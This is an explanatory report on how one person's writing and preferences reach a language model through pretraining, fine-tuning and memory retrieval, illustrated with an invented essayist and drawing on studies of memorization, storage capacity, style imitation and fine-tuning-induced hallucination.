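# How personal records shape AI models through pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

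## Background: personal records, three routes into a model, and three measures

A personal record is any stored text or data about one identifiable person, such as their writing, chat history, ratings or stated wishes. It can influence a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by three routes. A developer may include the record in the huge text collection a model first learns from. Someone may train an existing model further on it. Or software may store it outside the model and add the relevant part to the model's input when someone asks a question. The route affects how long the influence lasts, who can change it and how well it suits the person.

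### Weights, tokens and input

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a large language model as a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes which token is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats the process. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. A training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights ordinarily stay fixed when people later use the model.

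The input, or context, is all the text the model has when it produces an answer: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that software has added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a statistical model as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *ŷ*. The function keeps no memory between uses, so anything new since training has to come through *x*. Even the earliest chatbots could hold a coherent conversation only because hidden text in the input gave the model the conversation's history. A record of a person can therefore affect the output either by changing *f* or by being part of *x*.

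### The stages of training

Developers set a model's weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes an open model with about 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learned only to predict the next token, using 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. A personal web page of 1,500 tokens would be one ten-billionth of that collection.

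Midtraining came next. It used the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more long documents, reasoning, code and examples of following instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the word has no standard definition, and uses it for a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general data and is typically shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. Since the task does not change, it is simplest to count midtraining as a late part of pretraining.

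Post-training is the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In preference fine-tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the better one. The K2 Team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

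In this report, a route is the point at which a record acts on a model: pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. Most people whose records enter a model through pretraining never chose this. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call them data subjects in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* and point out that many have no idea their pages are in the web crawls, though some people now publish with future models in mind. Fine-tuning data comes from a narrower group of people. For example, Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one well-known set of preference pairs. The "human preferences" a model learns from such data reflect a few annotators' choices, with no input from ordinary users. One person's record acts on a model through fine-tuning only when that person's own words or choices are in the data, either alone or pooled with other people's.

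### What counts as a preference

Mara is an invented person who writes essays and fiction. She wants blunt criticism of her drafts, eats fish but no meat, and dislikes being congratulated.

Mara's personal record is close to what European law calls personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in *What is personal data?* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission). Identification can be indirect, so a page that never names her is still a record of her if her town, job and publisher together point to nobody else. Her preference record is the part of her personal record that shows what she wants or values, which excludes facts such as her date of birth.

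Evidence of a person's preferences varies in quality. When Mara states a wish outright, her words define its scope, so "no meat" rules out even dishes she has never encountered. When she rates answers, the ratings show that one was better than another on that occasion, but not why. She may have marked an answer down for its congratulations or for its length. A system can also infer wishes from her behaviour, but this evidence is weaker still, because someone who orders grilled fish ten times may also like lamb.

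Products mix these sources. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* separates details a user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a diet, from information it draws from past chats, such as a passing remark about liking Thai food. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the saved details can include ones ChatGPT stored on its own because they looked useful, so a saved detail may come from Mara's instruction or a program's guess.

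The sources can also disagree. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices imply. Ziems and colleagues apply this distinction to assistants, using the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A model fitted to that behaviour will give them, while one fitted to the student's goal of learning the subject might offer hints. Mara could have the same problem if she asks for blunt criticism but, after a bad week, rates gentle reviews higher. No amount of data can settle whether the model should follow her request or her ratings, so someone has to decide, preferably Mara.

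### The same record in three forms

Suppose Mara puts her wishes on her website:

> If you read a draft of mine, tell me bluntly what is wrong with it. Please don't congratulate me on anything. If you're cooking, I eat fish but not meat.

In a pretraining corpus, this page is ordinary text, with nothing marking it as important or as a set of instructions. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to common training software, shows the format, which is a single text field. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on this page makes the token "no" slightly more likely after "fish yes, meat".

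Mara's page may be dropped before then, because developers filter web text for quality and to remove personally identifiable information. Some filters discard documents to which a small model trained on Wikipedia assigns a low probability. Ziems and colleagues observe that this mainly preserves neutral, semi-formal prose in the third person, so such a filter might discard Mara's page, which is chatty and in the first person.

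For fine-tuning, somebody has to turn the wishes into examples. A supervised example pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give. The request might ask for comments on one of Mara's paragraphs, and the answer might be "The second sentence repeats the first. Cut it." Another example might pair a question about dinner with a recipe for mackerel. A preference example needs two answers to the same request. OpenAI's guide to preference fine-tuning specifies a file with one example per line, each with a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred one. If Mara writes that she has finished her novel, the preferred output could ask which chapter worries her most, and the non-preferred one could open with "Congratulations!" The training may change all the model's weights or only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays fixed.

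These examples demonstrate what Mara wants without stating it, whereas the web page describes it. *Tell, don't show* (2023) treats descriptions and demonstrations as separate things a model can learn from. Either can reach a model through pretraining or fine-tuning. Somebody could fine-tune a model on Mara's description of herself, and a web crawl could pick up a forum where she thanks the harshest critics and ignores the kind ones. A comparison between routes has to use the same form in each, or any difference it finds may come from the form instead of the route.

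The third form is a stored note:

> Wants blunt criticism of drafts. Eats fish, not meat. Dislikes congratulations.

The note is kept in a memory store, a collection of personal records outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes such a store as a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. When Mara asks for a dinner idea, software searches the store, finds the line about fish and adds it to the input with her question. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's weights. If the search misses the line, the model answers as it would for anyone.

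Simply pasting everything Mara ever wrote into a model's input would not give it a memory, even though some models now accept inputs long enough to hold several novels. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for systems that also decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and when to delete.

One record can take several routes. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on. Mara's note about fish could then shape tonight's answer through retrieval and also become training data for a later model. Deleting the note after that would not remove the copy in the training data.

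### Durability, controllability and fidelity

Durability is how well a record's effect survives further training, a change of model and the passage of time if Mara does nothing more. The effect can end even if the record is unchanged. OpenAI, for example, keeps fine-tuned models available only until their base model shuts down. For gpt-4.1 that date is January 14, 2027, and a version tuned to Mara would become unavailable then, even if she had kept every training example.

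Controllability describes who can see, correct, limit or remove a record's effect, and how far they can do so. Who has this control matters as much as how far it goes. A developer may be able to retrain a model without Mara's page, but that is of little use to her if the developer will not do it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with weights with the question of where exactly in them the user's birthday is.

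Notes are easier to remove, but a record and its effect may have to be removed separately. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

Fidelity is how closely the model's behaviour matches what this particular person wants, rather than what similar people want. Testing it requires a situation that the record does not spell out. The test checks whether the model does what Mara would want and whether it would act differently for another essayist her age. Without the second check, a model could pass by serving the average writer. Fidelity also includes not applying a preference where it does not belong. The benchmark *PairPref* (2026) tests this with cases where the preference stays valid and the request stays fixed, but the situation changes so that the preference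 should guide only one of the two answers. For example, Mara wants bluntness about her own drafts. If she asks for help with comments on a nervous student's first story, a model that makes those comments blunt has followed the record but not done what she wants.

An effect can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and a durable effect is not always desirable. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) contrast "I had a bagel for breakfast", which should not count as current even the next day, with "I work as a teacher", which may hold for years. They add that the same kind of information can be long-term for one user and temporary for another, so the type of fact does not determine how long it lasts. If Mara gives up fish in the spring, a model that absorbed her old web page and still suggests mackerel in the autumn shows a lasting effect that has become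 unfaithful, even though the model has not changed.

An effect can also be faithful but hard to remove. An adapter trained on hundreds of Mara's annotated drafts might match her taste in criticism better than any three-line note, but it would contain no line she could delete. She could discard the whole adapter, if she or the service stores it separately, but not just the part about congratulations. If a developer had instead trained one set of weights on her ratings and thousands of others, she would have no separate adapter to discard. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes a design for personalised assistants, describes a similar trade-off between text notes, which are visible and editable, and knowledge in the weights, which feels native but is less transparent.

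### Knowing a fact and acting on it

We say a model knows that Mara eats no meat if it answers correctly when asked whether she does. It acts on that fact if the fact changes its answers to requests that don't mention it, such as requests for a week of dinners, a restaurant for her birthday or a packed lunch. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model has the relevant knowledge about a task but fails to use it when choosing what to do. The paper studies decision problems, not diets, but the same gap would exist if a model stated Mara's diet correctly and then planned her a dinner with chicken.

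Standard retrieval scores measure whether the right document reached the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* points out that they don't measure whether the model then used it correctly. A good dinner plan doesn't show that the model used Mara's record either, since a model that recommends lentils to everybody will also satisfy her. Han and colleagues ask whether a memory is "merely recalled" or causally improves later behaviour. Answering that requires comparing the model's responses to the same request with and without the record.

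A model can also act on a person's preference without being able to state it. If Mara prefers curt criticism, a model fine-tuned on curt reviews of her drafts may produce more curt reviews, yet give a stock answer about balanced feedback when someone asks what kind of criticism she prefers.

When a record is in the pretraining data, the model must also connect the Mara on the web page with the person now typing. A memory store already has that connection because its notes are attached to her account, and so does a personal adapter because the service loads it only for her. Pretraining leaves the model with only a fact about somebody called Mara. If she signs in under another name and asks what to cook, nothing in the model's input links her to her page, even if the model could recite it word for word.

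## How much of one person's writing a model retains from pretraining

A model retains very little of most people's writing. The amount depends on how often the same facts or sentences recur in the training text, how large the model is, and what else it has to learn from that text.

### What one reading changes

Pretraining reduces an error called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In "I eat fish but not meat", the loss on "meat" is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the probability was one eighth.

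A single page has little effect on the weights, because the training program averages the loss over a large batch of text before each update. With batches of about a million tokens, a common size in research experiments, a 1,500-token page supplies about 0.14% of one update. At that batch size, a run of 15 trillion tokens would take about 14 million updates, and the later ones keep changing the same weights to fit other text. Most of Mara's page is also easy to predict for a model that has never seen it, because its grammar and stock phrases are common, so only the surprising words carry information about her.

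A model can retain a measurable trace of text that appears only once in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. One model's corpus in each pair also contained extra passages, biographies, chats and test questions, each inserted a random number of times between 0 and 256. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a test question once raised accuracy on some tests. The 8-billion-weight model's loss on Wikipedia passages fell detectably at 4 copies, but it needed 16 copies to continue the passages word for word more often than chance would explain. When the researchers trained on 500 billion tokens instead, the same number of copies left weaker memories on nearly every test. Current corpora are at least 30 times larger than that.

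A model may retain little usable information from its training text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of up to 3 billion weights and then let them look up documents while answering questions. Documents from a model's own training data gave 72–92% of the improvement that new documents gave. Some of that gain may come from having the right passage next to the question, but a model that could recall its training documents would have gained much less.

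### Stored facts and facts a model can use

Retention is hard to measure with real people because nobody knows exactly how many pages mention them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, and a program chose the other details at random. The program then turned the details into six-sentence biographies. A model cannot infer from general knowledge that Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people, studied communications, so a reliably correct answer has to come from her biography.

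The researchers pretrained a model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked it about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model the question format without revealing the test answers.

When each person had one fixed biography, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times did no better. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

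Allen-Zhu and Li then used a simple classifier to test where in a biography each fact could be read from the model's internal state. With single biographies, the classifier could not identify the employer until the words just before it. The model had learned which company came after a particular sequence of birthday, city and university. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer as soon as the model had processed the person's name. A model that has seen Mara's page many times in identical form might therefore complete her sentence about fish but fail when asked what she eats.

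These older experiments used models with a few hundred million weights, trained only on biographies. But Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-weight model trained mostly on web text. After 16 exact copies of a biography, the model filled in missing details almost perfectly when the prompt supplied most of the rest of the text, but much less well when it supplied only the name. When a biography was repeated many times, paraphrases led to better answers from the name alone than exact copies did.

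### How many bits fit

A later paper in the same *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured models' storage capacity in bits. An invented person's attributes come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a corpus can include many exposures to the same fact.

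Estimates of capacity vary with the method. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings, which contain no pattern to learn and have to be memorised. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight using random labels. In all of these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

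For real text, Morris and colleagues separate a model's memory of a particular document from its general skill at predicting language. They measure how many bits it takes to encode the document using a reference model, which represents general knowledge, and how many fewer it takes using the trained model as well. If Mara's page takes 3,000 bits with the reference model alone and 2,900 with both, the trained model holds 100 bits of information specific to that page.

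Even at the highest estimate, a model can store little of each page. A model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, which is 1 bit for every 520 tokens if spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens. Mara's million words are about 1.3 million tokens, so her share would be about 2,600 bits, enough for the attributes of 54 invented people. In a model the size of K2-Horizon, with 375 billion weights, her share would be about 15 kilobytes, if the estimate holds at that size.

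Models do not divide their capacity evenly among texts, though. Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceeded the models' capacity, the models memorized less of individual texts and learned general patterns instead. Rare facts also interfere with each other. In the 2024 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of people who each appeared less than once on average. This filler cut the models' capacity for the facts in the remaining eighth 20-fold when each of those facts appeared 100 times. Filler that repeated the same few facts did not cause this loss. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a good site, reduced the loss to twofold.

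### The mixing-ratio threshold

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on something closer to a real corpus, a mix of filtered web text and biographies of invented people. They varied the mixing ratio, which is the share of training tokens that comes from biographies. Each time a biography appeared, its five sentences were in a new order with newly drawn wording. To test a fact, they gave the model an opening such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only an exact completion as correct.

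Models learned sharply more once the ratio of biography text in the training mix passed a threshold, rather than improving in proportion to the ratio. Models with 410 million weights, trained on 32 billion tokens with 1.28 million people in the mix, scored near zero at every ratio up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. Models with 70 million weights and 320,000 people improved less abruptly, from under 1% at a ratio of 0.25 to 7% at 0.3 and 58% at 0.45. Similar jumps appeared in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, in shorter runs with fewer people.

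More training did not make up for a low ratio. Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-weight run at ratio 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, but accuracy was still near zero after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. The table adds exposure counts for the shorter runs, calculated from a biography length of about 100 tokens.

| Weights | People | Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
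|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 320,000 | 0.2 | about 3,000 | near zero |
| 70 million | 320,000 | 0.4 | about 400 | 40% |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 0.2 | about 200 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 0.3 | about 75 | near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 0.4 | about 100 | about 80% |

The number of exposures alone does not predict what a model will retain. The 410-million-weight model learned most of the facts from 100 exposures at one ratio but almost none from 200 exposures at another.

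Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and training pushes it towards the use of that capacity that lowers the total loss most. If a fact comes up at a fraction *f* of all positions in the training text, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The same capacity could instead be used to predict web text better. Loss on web text falls with capacity *M* roughly as a constant plus *A*/*M*^α, so using one more bit for web text lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*M*^(1+α). The fact is worth storing only if *f* is larger than that reduction.

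The invented people all appear equally often, so their facts become worth storing at about the same point, which makes accuracy jump. Larger models have already learned the most useful general patterns, so the next bit of capacity used for web text helps them less, and facts become worth storing at a lower frequency. The researchers predicted from the web-text loss that this threshold frequency would fall as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.283, and they measured an exponent of 1.152.

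The frequency of each fact therefore matters more than the size of the whole collection. In a test by Gu and colleagues, a 410-million-weight model learned nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people at a ratio of 0.2. When they discarded half the people and kept the ratio the same, each remaining person came up twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy was 1.2%.

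The theory describes an ideal model trained for as long as necessary, but real training runs are limited. As the ratio fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially. A score of zero after 3,000 exposures could therefore mean that the model would never learn the facts or that learning them would take impractically long. The difference matters little to a developer with a limited budget.

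### One million words by Mara

Suppose Mara has published a million words, and all of them are in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Her writing makes up about one token in 11 million.

The ratio of 0.3 was the share of all the invented people together, so it can't be compared directly with Mara's share. In the run that succeeded at 0.4, each invented person's text made up about one token in 3.2 million, only three or four times Mara's share. But that text states the same five facts over and over, so each fact came up once in every 320 million tokens. Mara writes about many things, and if she mentions ten times in her million words that she doesn't eat meat, that fact comes up once in 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly 5,000 times less often.

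Matching the successful run would take about 47,000 statements of her diet. If the measured exponent held up to a model a thousand times larger, with 410 billion weights, that threshold would fall about 2,900-fold, to 16 statements. With the predicted exponent, it would fall to 7.

Neither number is a forecast. The exponent comes from models of at most 6.9 billion weights, and over a thousandfold extrapolation a small error in it changes the answer severalfold. The theory also gives the frequency at which a fact is worth storing, not the number of times a model must read the fact to store it. With sixteen statements scattered through 15 trillion tokens, a model has very few chances to learn a fact and plenty of time to forget it in between. In the Hubble experiments, models did not retain the inserted texts at the end of training if those texts appeared only in the first quarter. Unlike a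 set of uniform biographies mixed with web text, a real corpus contains facts that differ in how hard they are to learn, and Gu and colleagues expect this to blur the threshold.

Repeating a fact still helps, and repeating it in different words helps more. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents, so forty copies of Mara's page may count as one, while an interview, a review and a profile that each mention her diet would all remain. Varied wording also makes the fact easier to recall from her name, as with the five biographies per person. Other people's pages about her count as much as her own, and may work better because they are more likely to use her name. Her own page might say "I eat fish but not meat", and in the 2023 experiments, replacing pronouns with the person's full name generally made facts easier to extract.

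Models also retain more from short statements, since these can recur more often in the same amount of text. Gu and colleagues continued training a model with 410 million weights on a mix that included Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 real people. They then added short lines giving only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall share of biography text fixed. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original biography text, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many.

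All of this concerns facts such as employers and birth dates. A preference like Mara's for blunt criticism is harder to score, and a model could learn that she has it without ever being blunt with her.

### Verbatim text and recognising the author

Large models memorise some long texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 models with 70 billion weights had apparently memorised most of several books, and some in full. Memorisation varied widely between books. Some models reproduced only particular passages, possibly because those passages also appeared in other sources. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-complete copies of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model with safeguards. Both books are widely quoted, so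 their sentences probably occur in the training data far more often than those of an ordinary novel.

A correct completion is weaker evidence of memory when the text is predictable. Morris and colleagues trained models on large, carefully deduplicated text collections. The models completed some training passages, but they completed passages outside the training data at almost the same rate. If a model finishes Mara's sentence "Please don't congratulate me on" with "anything", it may be relying on general patterns of English rather than memory of her writing.

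Recognising an author requires going the other way, from the text to the name. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this with invented chats in which each username belonged to a character with a particular persona. Given a persona and ten usernames, the 8-billion-weight model picked the right username 34% of the time when the chats had appeared 64 times in training, compared with 10% for guessing. Given a username and ten personas, it did little better than chance, although it had memorised the chats. So a model may learn a connection between a person and their traits that shows up in only one direction.

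However, a persona describes someone's interests and circumstances, whereas recognising Mara by her style would mean naming her from how she writes. A fair test would need two models that differ only in whether her essays were in the training data, and unpublished passages by her and other essayists on the same subjects. Without the second model and the matched subjects, a correct guess could come from the topic or a biographical clue. On the knapsack account, style might be easier to pick up than facts, because a habit such as ending paragraphs on a short sentence recurs throughout a million words, unlike a remark about fish. But the model would also have to connect the habit to her name, which may appear only in the byline. This is conjecture, and the username result supports it only weakly.

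### A widely quoted writer and an unknown one

Popularity affects which facts real models retain in roughly the way the threshold account predicts. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and used each article's page views as a rough measure of how often its subject appears on the web. For each model in several open families, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. This threshold was generally lower for larger models, so a large model may correctly answer questions about a little-known writer that a smaller model from the same developer gets wrong.

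A large model is therefore likely to retain the main facts of a widely quoted writer's life, the views that others often repeat, and some of the most copied passages word for word. Coverage will still be patchy. Wei and colleagues found that a model could memorise one detail from a biography and miss another in the same document. The writer's fame alone does not make a model more likely to retain an opinion the writer expressed once, in a minor essay.

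Training on text about famous writers can indirectly help a model answer questions about unknown ones. In the 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on varied biographies of some people and a single biography of each of the others. The model also became much better at answering questions about the people with one biography, apparently because it had learned to attach facts to names in general. This helps the model recall facts it has stored, but facts about an unknown writer may appear too rarely for it to store them.

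Often there may be no detectable sign that such a writer was in the corpus. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well one can tell from a model's loss on a text whether it trained on that text, and checked the formula on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts that this test does no better than guessing on an average text. Mara's page would still have slightly affected the model's general command of English, as every page does, but the model would be practically the same without it. She would need other people to write about her to have a good chance of being known by name.

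## Supervised fine-tuning on a person's own words

Mara's million words, about 1.3 million tokens, are a negligible part of a pretraining corpus but plenty for fine-tuning. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1.16 million tokens from one volunteer's private messages. When all the training text comes from one person, a habit of that person's writing appears in almost every batch.

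### From letters to training examples

Private messages supply both the input and the target answer for a supervised example. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) split people's message histories into conversations wherever there was a gap of more than six hours. For each reply, the input was the conversation up to that point and the target was what the person wrote. Guo and colleagues paired messages using a five-minute window and removed many short acknowledgements, so their model had little chance to learn how often the volunteer would just write "ok".

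Essays and books aren't replies to anything, so someone has to invent an input for each passage. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, cut the complete works of 30 living authors into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what happens in each one. Each input was an instruction to write an excerpt of a given length with that content in the named author's style, and the target was the author's own text. The alternative is to leave the input empty, which makes the training much like pretraining on one person's work.

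### The loss and the adapter

For an input *x* and a target with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss, usually computed only on the target, so the model learns to write Mara's replies but not her friends' messages. The loss rewards only the exact words she used. If she wrote "Cut the second paragraph", the model gets no credit for "The second paragraph has to go", though Mara would have been happy with either. The loss also doesn't depend on whether she meant what she wrote. If she once told a host, out of politeness, that the lamb looked wonderful, training makes that reply more likely too.

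Most of these experiments with messages train an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces each chosen weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, the setting Guo and colleagues used, *B* is 4,096 × 4 and *A* is 4 × 4,096, so together they have 32,768 trainable numbers, or 0.2% of the original count. *CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues, 2026) explains that *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Separate adapters on the same fixed model cannot overwrite each other, so a service could train one for Mara and another for her neighbour.

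The adapter's small size also limits the damage fine-tuning does to the model. Guo and colleagues found that training all the weights on the volunteer's messages made the model substantially worse, and Shi and colleagues noticed that an adapter reduced sudden changes of topic. But although the change is stored only in the adapter, *BA* contributes to every token the model produces while the adapter is loaded, including its answers to questions unrelated to Mara.

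### Documents about Mara and answers in her voice

The table shows examples from two datasets that someone could make from Mara's record.

| Dataset | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about her | (empty) | Mara, an essayist, eats fish but not meat. |
| Documents about her | (empty) | When Mara finished her novel, her editor skipped the congratulations and sent a list of weak chapters. She was delighted. |
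| Answers in her voice | A friend asks what to cook on Saturday | Anything with fins. |
| Answers in her voice | A friend sends her a first short story | Congratulations! I cried at the ending. |

The documents teach the model claims about Mara, but it still speaks as an assistant and may or may not act on them. Documents also leave out whatever their writer did not notice or think to record, as *Personality Latents* (2026) points out about character profiles. For example, a profile of Mara would not list every place where she leaves out a comma.

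The answers contain those habits, but they teach the model to speak as Mara rather than to speak to her in the way she likes. She congratulates a nervous friend but hates being congratulated, so a model trained on her replies could greet her finished novel with "Congratulations!" To learn how to treat her, the model needs examples addressed to her, usually written by someone else, such as an editor's blunt notes on her drafts.

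Fine-tuning might therefore transfer Mara's style, facts about her, her opinions, or rules for how to treat her. A model can pick up one of these without the others, and the evidence is strongest for style.

### Style

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave AI models the same task. Readers saw an original passage and chose which of two imitations was closer to it in style. Readers from the same writing programmes strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only instructions and 20 sample excerpts. When GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on the author's complete works, these readers chose its version about 74% of the time, and general readers chose it about 80% of the time. The median cost was $81 per author.

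The two conditions differed in more than the training method. The prompted passages came from three models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model losing the usual style of an AI assistant. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the fine-tuned passages relied less on clichés. Comparing each fine-tuned model with one trained on a different novelist's work would show how much of the improvement was specific to the author.

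Shi and colleagues tested whether AI models could pass for ordinary people in chats with their acquaintances. After three minutes of chat, each participant judged whether they had been talking to the person they knew or to an AI. Real people passed 71% of the time. A small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, passed 42% of the time after fine-tuning on a person's messages, and 44% when it could also look up memories. The best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25% of the time with the same memory system, and participants often recognised prompted models by their excessive enthusiasm. With memories, the small model passed 25% of the time when fine-tuned on 500 examples and 35% when fine-tuned on 4,000.

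More data helped in that experiment, but the amount of text made almost no difference for the novelists. Each novelist's collection was a complete body of published work, so even the smallest may have been large enough.

Passing as a particular person does not require sharing their opinions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell an acquaintance from a human impersonator in text chats. The judges reported relying on writing style, signs of personality and biographical facts, so a good imitation of Mara's punctuation might fool a friend for three minutes.

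### Opinions and the Dennett model

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, is the best-known early test of whether a fine-tuned model can reproduce a person's opinions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They cut the texts into 1,828 segments, paired each with an empty input and trained on the whole set four times. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without picking the best ones.

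Experts on Dennett's work had to pick his answer out of five. The researchers expected them to succeed about 80% of the time, but their success rate was 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. For two of the questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

The experts' other choices were split among four machine answers, averaging about 12% each. They chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as a typical machine answer, so they could often recognise him. Some of the machine's answers sounded like him but stated views he rejected. The experiment compared the fine-tuned model only with Dennett, not with the original GPT-3. Dennett was widely quoted, so GPT-3 may have learned many of his positions in pretraining. The result therefore does not show how much fine-tuning added.

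Guo and colleagues tested one volunteer, a private person, who answered 30 everyday questions and 30 about opinions. Judges ranked those answers against simulated ones. Seven friends ranked the real answer first most often, but five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, often preferred the simulations. The adapter helped mainly with everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. When asked to choose between big cities and smaller ones, the volunteer picked big cities. The model with only an adapter replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!" This reply has the right tone for a text message but gives no opinion, probably because few of the volunteer's messages mention cities.

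### New facts and fabrication

Facts about a private person are a harder case because the original model has probably never stored them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of new facts and facts it had already stored. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it increasingly gave wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) restates the finding that a model hallucinates more as the share of new knowledge in the data grows.

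Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They tracked accuracy on a third set of facts, which the model already knew but did not train on. Within the first two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the third set peaked at 93%. Over later passes, it learned about 95% of the unknown facts, and accuracy on the third set fell to 78%. When the researchers trained only on known facts, that accuracy stayed at about 96%, so training on the unknown facts had caused the drop.

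The cause seems to be interference between similar names. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes instead of names, even a million new facts did almost no harm. Mara and her friends have ordinary names, so facts about them are the kind that interfere. But the damage grew with the number of facts, so a few dozen about Mara would probably do far less damage than 8,000.

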